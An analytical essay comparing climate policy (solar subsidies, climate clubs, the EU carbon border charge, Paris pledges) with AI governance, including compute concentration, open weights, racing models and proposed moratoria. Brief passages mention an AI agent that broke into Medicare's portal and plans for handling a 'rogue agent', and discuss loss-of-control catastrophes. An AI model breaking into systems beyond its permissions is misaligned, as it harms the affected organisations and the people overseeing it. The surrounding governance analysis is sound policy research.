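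According to Our World in Data, the price of a solar module fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, after adjusting for inflation. The price dropped by roughly 20% each time the world's installed capacity doubled. Every buyer therefore makes panels slightly cheaper for later buyers, wherever they live.

This pattern alone doesn't prove that subsidies lowered the price, because cheaper panels also lead to more sales. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) calculated how much factors such as the amount of silicon, the module's efficiency and the size of the factory contributed to a fall of about 97% in module costs between 1980 and 2012. They attributed about 60% of the decline to policies that expanded the market, which gave companies a reason to do research and build at scale.

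*Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2023) uses a model of competition between solar panel manufacturers to estimate that subsidies increased the number of panels installed worldwide by 49% between 2010 and 2015, before counting the innovation they caused. Counting that innovation raised the estimated benefits to society by at least 22%. A subsidy in one country also increased installations in others.

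Both estimates depend on assumptions about what companies would have done without subsidies, but the benefits abroad were probably much larger than any leakage. Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reposts a summary from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), states that solar and wind have outpaced the most optimistic forecasts since the Paris Agreement. Germany and China brought this about without needing to be altruistic, since both wanted the jobs and the industry. Neither required other countries to do the same.

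### Climate clubs

Cheap solar panels make cutting emissions less expensive, but a country can still free ride by leaving the cuts that remain costly to others. To discourage this, the economist William Nordhaus proposed in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that a group of countries form a club with a common minimum carbon price. Members would put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much carbon went into making them. The tariff is meant to make staying outside the club expensive.

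Nordhaus simulated a climate club among 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, the club did not last. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate with tariffs of their own. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) model the effects of retaliation and argue that a promise not to retaliate isn't credible, because countries hold back from tariffs only when they expect others to do the same.

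In a hypothetical example with ten identical countries, each country that contributes to climate protection loses a net 0.7, and a tariff war between any two countries loses each of them 0.2. Countries in the club trade freely with each other, as do countries outside it, but every member has a tariff war with every outsider.

| Countries already in the club | Trade gain from joining | Gain after the climate cost of 0.7 |
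|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8 | −2.5 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −1.3 |
| 6 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Joining is worthwhile only once seven others have joined. A club of all ten is stable because any member that left would lose 1.1, but having no club is also stable. If a few enthusiasts start a club and it stops growing at four or five members, the result is tariff wars, with most of the world still outside.

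In a laboratory experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg let groups vote on whether to link trade to the public good. In one version, a single vote imposed the link on everyone. In the other, the link took effect only if the number of players voting for it passed the tipping point. Groups linked the two issues more often under the first rule but then coordinated less successfully. They did better overall under the second, especially when trade mattered little compared with the public good. The ozone treaty similarly combined trade restrictions with a minimum number of members.

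### The EU's carbon border charge

No countries have formed a climate club with the tariffs Nordhaus proposed. The closest policy in force is the EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which is much milder. As Umweltbundesamt's *Export Carbon Leakage* (2026) explains, the mechanism applies the EU's own carbon price to the emissions from making certain imported goods. Other imports, such as shoes and software, face no extra charge, even if they come from a country with dirty power stations.

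The EU's carbon border charge covers iron, steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Addressing Carbon Leakage in the EU*. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after a trial period in which importers only had to report emissions. Firms that import no more than 50 tonnes a year are exempt from some of the obligations. In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the charge to some products made from these materials.

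The charge will replace free allowances, which the EU is withdrawing from the same industries between 2026 and 2034, according to Frontier Economics. European producers keep almost all of their free allowances in the first year, so the charge on imports starts very small. Importers don't start buying certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027. It is therefore too early to know how well the charge prevents leakage.

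The charge also does not protect EU exporters in foreign markets. A German steelmaker that exports to Egypt pays for its carbon, while its competitors there may not. Bruegel expects this to sustain pressure for free allowances. Some EU members and parts of the chemical industry have asked for slower increases in the carbon price or longer free allocation, and the most extreme proposals would abandon the carbon market.

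The charge gives other governments a reason to price carbon, because the EU deducts any carbon price the producer has already paid. Suppose a Turkish mill ships steel whose production emitted 1,000 tonnes of CO₂, and the EU price is €75 a tonne. Once the charge applies in full, the importer owes the EU €75,000. If Turkey charges €30 a tonne, the importer owes the EU €45,000 and the other €30,000 goes to the Turkish treasury. The total carbon cost is the same, so Turkey gains revenue without making its exports to Europe less competitive.

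Turkey passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for a carbon market, and China extended its national carbon market from power stations to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. The EU may have influenced how soon these governments acted and which industries they chose, but the dates alone can't show that they wouldn't have acted anyway. China had planned to include heavy industry since 2017, four years before the Commission proposed the border charge. Passing a law also doesn't guarantee that emissions will fall. Turkey's emissions rose in 2025 by more than those of any other major economy except the United States, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century*.

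### What the Paris pledges have changed

The world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. That is about 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), which covers UNEP's latest annual report. The difference is too small to tell whether emissions have peaked. Fossil fuel emissions rose slightly, but Hindustan Times' *Emissions didn't spike in 2025* (2026) explains that lower emissions from land use offset the increase, partly because wildfires released less.

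UNEP projects warming of 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies. It projects 2.6°C if countries fully carry out their pledges and continue with similar efforts, and about 2.1°C if they also meet their net-zero targets. The Paris Agreement aimed for well below 2°C and, if possible, 1.5°C. UNEP now considers exceeding 1.5°C unavoidable. To return to that level by the end of the century, the world would have to cut its emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges add up to a cut of 11–15%.

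The outlook was worse when countries signed the Paris Agreement, with projections of 3–3.5°C of warming, according to UNEP's 2025 report. UNEP credits climate policies with reducing emissions, and fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters expected ten years ago. It is much harder to establish how much of this is due to the agreement itself. The EU's carbon market and Germany's solar subsidies were at least ten years old by 2015, and cheaper solar panels would have reduced emissions even without a pledge. The agreement may still have encouraged governments to go further.

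The agreement did not stop the United States from leaving. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, which NDTV attributes to higher electricity demand and a rebound in coal power. The increase was about 0.2% of world emissions, and more than half of the annual reduction estimated above for the EU's carbon market. It isn't leakage, because Europe's carbon price didn't cause it, and world emissions would have been higher without the European market. But the increase was larger than any other country's, and no other member of the agreement could prevent it.

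In the 2026 report, the gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies would achieve appears to have narrowed. Most of the narrowing came from UNEP removing the American pledge from the calculation after the United States withdrew.

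## How far is AI risk like climate change?

The EU's carbon market cut emissions with fairly little leakage, and subsidies in Germany and China made solar panels cheaper for everyone. Whether AI laws could do something similar depends on how closely AI risk resembles climate change. Both involve a global public good, but they differ in several ways that affect what one region can achieve.

### Who creates the risk

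Every country emits greenhouse gases, and so does nearly everyone who drives, farms or heats a home. But very few organisations build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Stanford HAI counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and five from South Korea. OpenAI produced 19 of these models, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Researchers choose the models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive.

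The most capable models come from an even smaller group. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines many tests into one index of capability. Every model that set a new record on the index between June 2025 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

Developers need large numbers of specialised chips to train and run these models, and most of the chips are in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, leaving about 18% for everyone else. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

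China's share looks smaller when researchers count chips by owner instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70%, and Google alone owned about a quarter. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it probably understates what they can use.

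Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, open models and systems that choose which posts and adverts people see. A rule covering only those five developers would therefore leave plenty of computing power for others, although OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their share.

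On these figures, AI should be easier to govern than the climate. The American government could regulate most frontier developers by itself, whereas the EU's carbon market covers only a few per cent of world emissions. But a government that is able to act may not have a strong reason to. Olson's large country paid for a shared good because it received a large part of the benefit. Most frontier developers are in the United States, so American companies would bear most of the cost of making frontier AI safer, while much of the benefit would go to people in other countries.

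### How the harm builds up

A tonne of carbon dioxide from Lagos warms the planet as much as a tonne from Leeds, and no single tonne causes a disaster. Some AI harms build up in the same way. One fake video or automated scam has little effect on a society, but millions of them might have a large one.

The AI risks that worry governments most could come from one event. A developer could lose control of a system, or a small group could use a model to help it release a pathogen. Caution by every other developer would not offset the harm, whereas a cut in emissions in one place offsets a rise in another.

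Emissions are also much easier to measure than AI risk. A government can calculate a power station's emissions from the fuel it burns, in a unit that is the same everywhere. There is no such unit for AI risk. Researchers can estimate a developer's computing power from its electricity use or chip purchases, but two developers with identical chips may take very different risks. Developers also disclose less than they used to. Stanford HAI found that the most capable models are now the least transparent, and that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

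Leakage is especially hard to detect in AI. Economists found it in climate policy by looking at trade records and satellite data on cement plants, but if a European law led an AI developer elsewhere to shorten its safety testing by a month, there might be no public record.

AI is also changing much faster than emissions are. World emissions barely changed between 2024 and 2025, but the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, quarterly sales will be four times as large in December 2027 as they were in June 2026, when the agent broke into Medicare's portal. Australia may only just have passed its law by then. The speed can also help regulators, because a developer can send a safety fix to all its users in the next update, whereas replacing a country's coal plants takes decades.

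### Profit and military power

Companies profit from the activities that create both risks. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter.

But carbon dioxide is only a by-product of the energy that people buy coal for. A factory can run just as well on solar electricity, which is why cheaper panels helped so much. With AI, the ability that customers pay for can be the same one that makes the system dangerous. A model that is good at finding security holes is useful both to a company that wants to fix them and to a criminal who wants to break in. It is hard to imagine a substitute, like the solar panel, that would keep the useful ability without the danger.

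AI developers have a commercial reason to fix everyday failures, because a firm that lets an agent handle its invoices wants the agent to follow instructions. Developers have much less reason to guard against a rare catastrophe whose victims would mostly not be their customers.

Governments have their own reasons to want powerful AI, whereas carbon emissions are only a by-product of things they want, such as military power. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, warn that the geopolitical benefits of AI may make states less willing to regulate it properly. Like CeSIA, they think national regulation may not be enough to protect even the country that adopts it.

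### A source that anyone can copy

Closing a coal-fired power station stops its emissions, but shutting down an AI model may achieve nothing if someone else has a copy. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. People with suitable hardware can then run and alter it, and no government can recall the copies. Stanford HAI reports that unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release for notable models in 2025, after access through the developer's own servers. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with unrestricted open weights in June 2026, according to Epoch AI.

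If one country lets a developer release a dangerous AI model, the risk can increase in every other country for as long as the model remains dangerous. A regulator can prevent this by acting before the release, but probably not by acting a week later.

Safety methods can be copied too. Once a developer has invented a test for dangerous behaviour, a thousand others can use it at no extra cost to the inventor. This is one of the main reasons for calling AI safety a public good.

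### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) considers how well that label fits. Its 16 co-authors include researchers at Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment and several Chinese institutions. The paper offers a research agenda instead of recommending particular policies.

Blomquist and colleagues describe the public good as having several layers. The technical layer is the safety and reliability of AI systems, along with the tools for testing them. Unlike clean air, this layer exists only if people build and maintain it. The knowledge layer is the scientific understanding of AI and how to govern it, which becomes more valuable as more people contribute. The institutional layer consists of arrangements such as incident-response plans, which other governments can adapt.

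They also distinguish safe AI, which would benefit everyone, from the resources needed to produce it. Chips, research money and skilled staff are scarce, and those who have them can withhold them. For example, Australia could give Fiji its plan for handling a rogue agent without losing anything, but Fiji would still need people who could read the server logs.

In their view, each supply type suits a different kind of safety work. They suggest that developing standards for assessing safety takes aggregate effort, with broad participation so that developers don't move to places with lighter rules. They consider basic safety monitoring a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Their examples of single-best-effort work are technical breakthroughs, such as better methods of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves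 as specified.

The example of standards doesn't fit very well, because one competent institution could write a good standard for the whole world, much as one team can discover a cure. Getting developers to follow it, however, requires broad participation.

#### Starting locally

Blomquist and colleagues see advantages in a "local first" approach. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the United States improved safety at home, which eventually contributed to international standards. Aviation and food safety also began with local or national concerns. Blomquist and colleagues argue that many AI problems appear locally first, so governments can start with the institutions they already have, and their measures may also reduce global risks.

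The Medicare breach fits this path well so far. A fairly minor accident led to a public inquiry and then to plans for a law that other countries could copy. But the approach depends on a warning that people survive and learn from. If the first serious loss of control were also a global catastrophe, local rules would have no time to spread. Blomquist and colleagues accept that advanced AI may eventually pose rapid, borderless risks. The incidents of 2026 give some reason to expect smaller accidents first, though not necessarily of the same kind.

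#### Diluted responsibility

Starting locally also helps with another of their worries, that calling safety a global public good makes it everyone's job, which could make the main developers less accountable. People can now reasonably say that leading AI companies and the governments of the countries where they operate should deal with the risks. If the job were everyone's, a company in San Francisco might ask why it should act before the rest of the world does.

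Climate negotiators faced a similar problem and adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", which gives some countries greater obligations than others. The case for this seems at least as strong with AI, since most of the risk comes from a handful of countries. Blomquist and colleagues note that developing countries may also fear that safety requirements will slow their access to AI, as they feared emissions limits would slow their industrialisation.

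#### When safety research makes AI more powerful

Some safety work can also make AI more capable, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might help people oversee the model, but it might also help developers build more sophisticated and riskier systems. Work that makes a model more reliable also improves its performance.

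Other safety work is easier to separate, such as testing protocols, plans for handling incidents, shutdown mechanisms, and tools that detect harmful content. A country could share these fairly freely, but it might hesitate to share research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), particularly if it saw the recipients as military rivals.

This means that publishing safety research may not always help. In the earlier formula, the country hopes for a large S, the reduction in risk elsewhere. If foreign developers use the same discovery to build more dangerous systems, part of its effect counts towards L instead. Developers can also describe work on capabilities as work on safety, a practice called "safety-washing", so a government that intends to fund safety may fund capabilities instead.

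### Which risks are like which goods?

The supply types are more useful for individual risks than for AI safety as a whole. The table gives the closest type for each main risk.

| Problem | Closest supply type | What one region can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developers lack good safety techniques | Single best effort | Fund the research and publish it |
| Attackers look for a capable model with poor safeguards | Weakest link | Little, unless the worst-protected model is its own |
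| Any developer could cause a catastrophic accident | Between weakest link and aggregate effort | Reduce the share of risk that its developers create |
| Scams, fake content and other diffuse harms add up | Aggregate effort | Reduce the total in proportion to its size |

Even research is only partly a case of single best effort. One country can supply a discovery for everyone, but a technique reduces risk only once developers use it, and careless developers may not adopt one that is expensive or makes their products worse. Reducing the risk may therefore still depend on the least willing developer.

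Deliberate misuse comes closest to a true weakest-link problem. If an attacker knows which of ten equally capable models has the worst safeguards and can get access to it, they will use that one, and making the other nine safer doesn't help.

Accidents belong in a different category because nobody is searching for the most careless developer, even though one accident is enough to harm everyone.

### Five developers

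Suppose each developer has some probability p of causing a global catastrophe over a given period, and the developers' risks are independent of one another. Each avoids a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the chance that all of them avoid one, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the total risk:

risk = 1 − ∏(1 − p)

The table shows the total for five developers. All the probabilities are invented.

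| Who reduces their risk | Five developers at 2% each | Leader at 8%, four others at 0.5% each |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| One of the five equal developers halves it | 8.7% | – |
| All five equal developers halve it | 4.9% | – |
| Only the leader halves it | – | 5.9% |
| Only the four others halve it | – | 8.9% |

When the developers are equal, a country that halves the risk from one developer lowers the total by about 0.9 percentage points. That reduction is worthwhile, and there would be none if safety were a pure weakest-link good. But even if the country closed its developer down, most of the risk would remain, with the total at 7.8%. Getting below 5% requires every developer to act.

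When one developer creates most of the risk, the government that regulates it can reduce the total more than all the other governments combined. Halving that developer's risk lowers the total by 3.9 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the other four developers all halve theirs. An agreement among the other four governments would therefore take a lot of diplomatic work for a small gain.

The totals are close to the 10% that simple addition would give in both cases. So when the probabilities are small, the risk of accidents adds up much as emissions do, even though the harm would come all at once. In this respect, accidents are more like climate change than polio.

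In this calculation, others can also cancel one country's effort, more easily when risk is evenly spread. If five developers each start at 2% and one halves its risk, the benefit disappears if the other four respond by increasing theirs to 2.25%. If a leader starts at 8% and halves its risk, the others would have to roughly triple theirs to cancel the benefit.

Real developers' risks are unlikely to be fully independent. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods, so the same hidden flaw could affect all of them. In the extreme case, all five would fail in the same circumstances. The total risk would then be 2% instead of 9.6%, but halving one developer's risk would not lower it, as with a weakest-link good. However, if one developer found the flaw and published a solution that the others adopted, the risk would fall for all five.

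Nobody knows which of these examples is closest to reality. The concentration of frontier AI suggests that developers contribute unequally to the risk, but the leader keeps changing. According to *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* in The Decoder, the lead on Epoch's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. A law that named one company would soon fail to cover the leader, but an American law that applied to every model above some level of capability would have covered all the record-holders in the year to June 2026. The most capable developer also isn't necessarily the most dangerous, since a careless company in fourth place might pose a greater risk.

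### When every jurisdiction has to act

All these examples involve few developers. The outlook for a region acting alone is much worse if a dangerous ability spreads to millions of people.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (somewhat harmful or mixed), but the urn might contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from doing something terrible, the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would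 cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade.

Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The American government learns of this early and bans nuclear physics outside secure facilities, which is about as strict as a national ban could be. The ban still fails, he argues, because the secret would probably leak, and even if it didn't, scientists in other countries would discover it for themselves.

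He calls this a Type-1 vulnerability. Easily copied AI that enabled small groups to make a pandemic weapon would be similar. Suppose 100 million people have access to such a system, and each has a one-in-ten-million chance of using it for mass murder in a given year. By the same formula as before, the chance that at least one of them does so is over 99.99%. If a country with a quarter of these people stopped every potential attacker on its territory, the chance would still be above 99.9%. If only 10 million people had access, the same country-wide prevention would reduce the risk from 63% to 53%. These numbers are also invented, but they show that even perfect prevention within one country can lose almost all its value as the technology spreads.

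Bostrom's other types don't all require every jurisdiction to act:

- In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating, such as launching a nuclear first strike before the enemy can. An agreement among those few could be enough.
- In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each do a little damage that adds up to a catastrophe. Bostrom's example is a more severe version of global warming. Most of the large contributors would have to act, but a few small ones could stay out.
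- In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology has a hidden danger that nobody intends or expects. Coordination alone wouldn't help, because even cooperating governments would decide to go ahead. One country's research might, if it revealed the danger in time.

A race to build frontier AI seems closest to Type-2a, in which Bostrom includes cases where rivals knowingly risk disaster. He imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years to be certain. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but might still have gone ahead for fear that Nazi Germany would get the atomic bomb first. AI developers who think their rivals are less careful face a similar choice.

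#### Objections to the vulnerable world

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns about the downsides of relying too much on governance.

Bostrom thinks a general defence against Type-1 threats would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world. That could be very dangerous, because a government with that power could use it to suppress its opponents and would be hard to remove. Someone who thinks a black ball is unlikely could reasonably prefer that risk to the surveillance.

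Real technologies have also been harder to misuse than the imagined bomb made of glass and metal. A nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of material that is difficult to produce. By Bostrom's count, only nine states had such weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima, and no terrorist group is believed ever to have had one. A pathogen designed with AI would also need equipment and materials. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs the machines. Such controls could still prevent some attacks after a dangerous model had spread to every country, but the companies would have to be monitored wherever they were.

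### Borrowing evidence from climate policy

Climate policy is a poor guide to correcting mistakes in AI policy. If a carbon price is too low, a government can see that emissions haven't fallen and raise the price. A country that sets its AI safety standard too low may find out only when something goes badly wrong.

The analogy can also make AI seem harder to govern than it is. Climate negotiators need broad participation because emissions come from everywhere. Policymakers who follow their example might spend years seeking a treaty among 190 countries when rules in one or two would cover most frontier AI development. Blomquist and colleagues warn that governments waste time if they negotiate over measures that individual organisations could carry out themselves, and also if they concentrate on individual firms when the problem needs international coordination.

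Leakage is the hardest thing to infer from the climate record. Cement is heavy and kilns last for decades, which helps explain why few firms moved when the EU introduced a carbon price. An AI company could rent computing power abroad without moving its staff, and a customer could switch to a foreign model in an afternoon. But a large developer leaving the United States and avoiding China would be competing for the remaining 18% or so of the world's AI computing power. The 13% leakage that Teusch and colleagues estimated for cement and steel could therefore be much too low for AI or somewhat too high. It also doesn't account for foreign rivals speeding up when they see a competitor slow down, which could happen even if nobody moves.

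## If one region regulates or slows down, do others overtake it?

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that a country that slows its own developers only hands the lead to a more dangerous rival. Abiri (2025) collects examples in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. At the 2025 AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. The same year, OpenAI told the American government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

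If this is right, leakage could exceed 100%, more than the climate studies found even in the worst cases. A steelworks that moves abroad emits roughly what it emitted before, but a rival that wins a race to build a powerful AI system may take a much bigger risk than the original leader would have.

Regulation backfires in this way only if it slows developers down, a rival is close enough to take advantage of the delay, and the rival's system is more dangerous than the one it replaces.

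### The break-even point

Suppose two developers are trying to build the first AI system powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe, and only the first one matters. The risk of catastrophe is 4% if the leader gets there first and 8% if the rival does. The leader has an 80% chance of being first, so the total risk is:

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 8% = 4.8%

A new law then halves the leader's risk to 2%, but it may also slow the leader down.

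| Leader's chance of being first | Risk from the leader | Risk from the rival | Total risk | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, without the law | 3.2% | 1.6% | 4.8% | – |
| 80%, with the law | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 0% |
| 70%, with the law | 1.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% | 44% |
| 60%, with the law | 1.2% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 80% |
| 50%, with the law | 1.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 109% |

The law reduces the total risk only if the leader still comes first more than about 53% of the time. In the bottom row, the risk from the leader falls by 2.2 percentage points but the risk from the rival rises by 2.4, so the law raises the total.

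The leader's break-even chance of coming first is p × (r − a) / (r − b), where p is its chance before the law, r is the rival's risk, and a and b are the leader's risk before and after the law. If the rival's risk were 20% instead of 8%, the leader would have to come first at least 71% of the time for the law not to raise the total risk. If the rival were no more dangerous than the unregulated leader, the law couldn't raise the total risk even if the leader were certain to lose.

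The longer the leader's lead, the longer it can delay and still be likely to be first. Suppose every four months of lead doubles the leader's odds of being first, so that an eight-month lead gives it the 80% chance in the example.

| Lead before the law | Chance of being first before the law | Longest delay before the law does harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 4.0 months |
| 4 months | 67% | 5.3 months |
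| 8 months | 80% | 7.2 months |
| 16 months | 94% | 13.0 months |

The longer a developer's lead, the longer the law can delay it without doing harm. Even when the two developers start level, the law can delay the regulated one by four months before it does harm, because the halved risk makes up for losing the race more often. If the rival's risk is 20%, the longest harmless delay for a developer with an eight-month lead drops from 7.2 months to 2.8.

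All these numbers are invented, but they show that the racing argument depends as much on how careless the rival is as on how close it is. The argument also depends on which country passes the law. An American law would slow OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together, so the relevant rival would be the best foreign developer. Australia does not lead in AI, so a law there would not give up a lead.

### How a race erodes safety

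The rival's risk in this example is fixed, but a real developer can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, so a team can make up for lower capability by being less careful. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

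A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than its rival's, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know this. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the rival would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, for a payoff of just under 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it expects 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is slightly more, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would do better by overtaking, so the leader stays at 0.6 and wins with a 40% risk of disaster.

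In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the two teams were fully hostile, the leader in this example would choose a safety level of 0.3 and the risk would be 70%.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities are random. If capability can vary as much as safety, their formulas give a 67% risk of disaster for two fully hostile teams that know each other's capability. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 42%, while having five fully hostile teams raises it to 83%. Two fully hostile teams that don't know either team's capability face a lower risk, 50%, because neither can tell when the race is close, so neither cuts safety as far as it would if it knew.

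The model has no regulator, but suppose we add a law to the example with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5. The law sets the leader's safety level and doesn't apply to the rival. The rival then chooses the highest safety level at which it still wins.

| Safety level required of the leader | Winner | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | Leader | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.7 | Rival | 0.4 | 60% |
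| 0.8 | Rival | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.9 | Rival | 0.6 | 40% |
| 1.0 | Rival | 0.7 | 30% |

A slightly stricter standard does the most harm, because the rival can overtake the leader only by being very careless. If the law requires the leader to be perfectly safe, the rival can overtake while being fairly careful, and the world ends up safer than it would be without the law. The government that passed the law might not see this as a success, since its own developer has lost.

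This result depends on no third team being close behind the rival, and on the race having a clear finish. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that AI may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. They note that later entrants often do better than the first because they can learn from the leader's research and know more about the market and the rules. If being first is worth little, developers have less reason to cut corners.

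### Safety gains spent on speed

A country might try to keep its lead by funding safety research and publishing the results, which slows nobody down. But Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) finds that states may respond to a safer technology by using it more recklessly, which is called risk compensation.

For example, suppose a state can deploy a cautious version of a new military AI system or a more powerful one. The cautious version has a 3% risk of causing a disaster and, if there is no disaster, a 50% chance of beating the rival's system. For the powerful version, these figures are 20% and 80%. If a disaster does the state 1 unit of harm and losing to the rival does 0.4, the expected harm is about 0.22 for the cautious version and 0.26 for the powerful one, so the state chooses the cautious version.

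Researchers then halve the powerful version's risk to 10%, which reduces its expected cost to 0.17. The state switches to that version, so the risk of disaster rises from 3% to 10%. The research makes the world safer only if it brings the powerful version's risk below 3%.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also gives reason to doubt that a narrower lead is always more dangerous. When the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, so a law that slows the leader could increase the shared risk. But when the two sides are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, the laggard cuts corners in the hope of winning anyway. The shared risk then falls if it catches up, because it no longer needs to cut corners.

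### When pausing serves the country that pauses

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a country could benefit from a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. A pausing state can still win, with no such risk, so a pause here is closer to slow, careful development than to giving up.

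A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1 because losing control of a superintelligence could be much worse than losing a race.

The next table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race (W = 1) in which capability largely determines who wins. It shows how high C has to be before each state prefers to pause.

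| Leader's chance of winning if both race | Leader pauses if the rival does | Leader pauses even if the rival races | Laggard pauses if the leader does | Laggard pauses even if the leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 14.8 |
| 90% | Any cost | 1.0 | 3.7 | 16.8 |

When neither state is ahead, both race if the harm from a catastrophe is below 1.6. If the harm is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these values, each wants to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause.

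A clear lead changes this. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning and C is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Their formulas imply that this pause still reduces the total risk from 15% to about 5%, because the leader still wins about two-thirds of the time. Even when the states are level, a pause by one reduces the total to about 12%.

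However, the model assumes that both states are equally dangerous when they race. As in the break-even formula, a rival that is no more dangerous than the original leader can't make the world worse off by winning. Someone who expects China to be much less careful than the United States, or the reverse, needn't accept the model's conclusion.

The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once. It ends when one side wins, although the loser might later build its own superintelligence. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers, whose answers vary widely. The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium.

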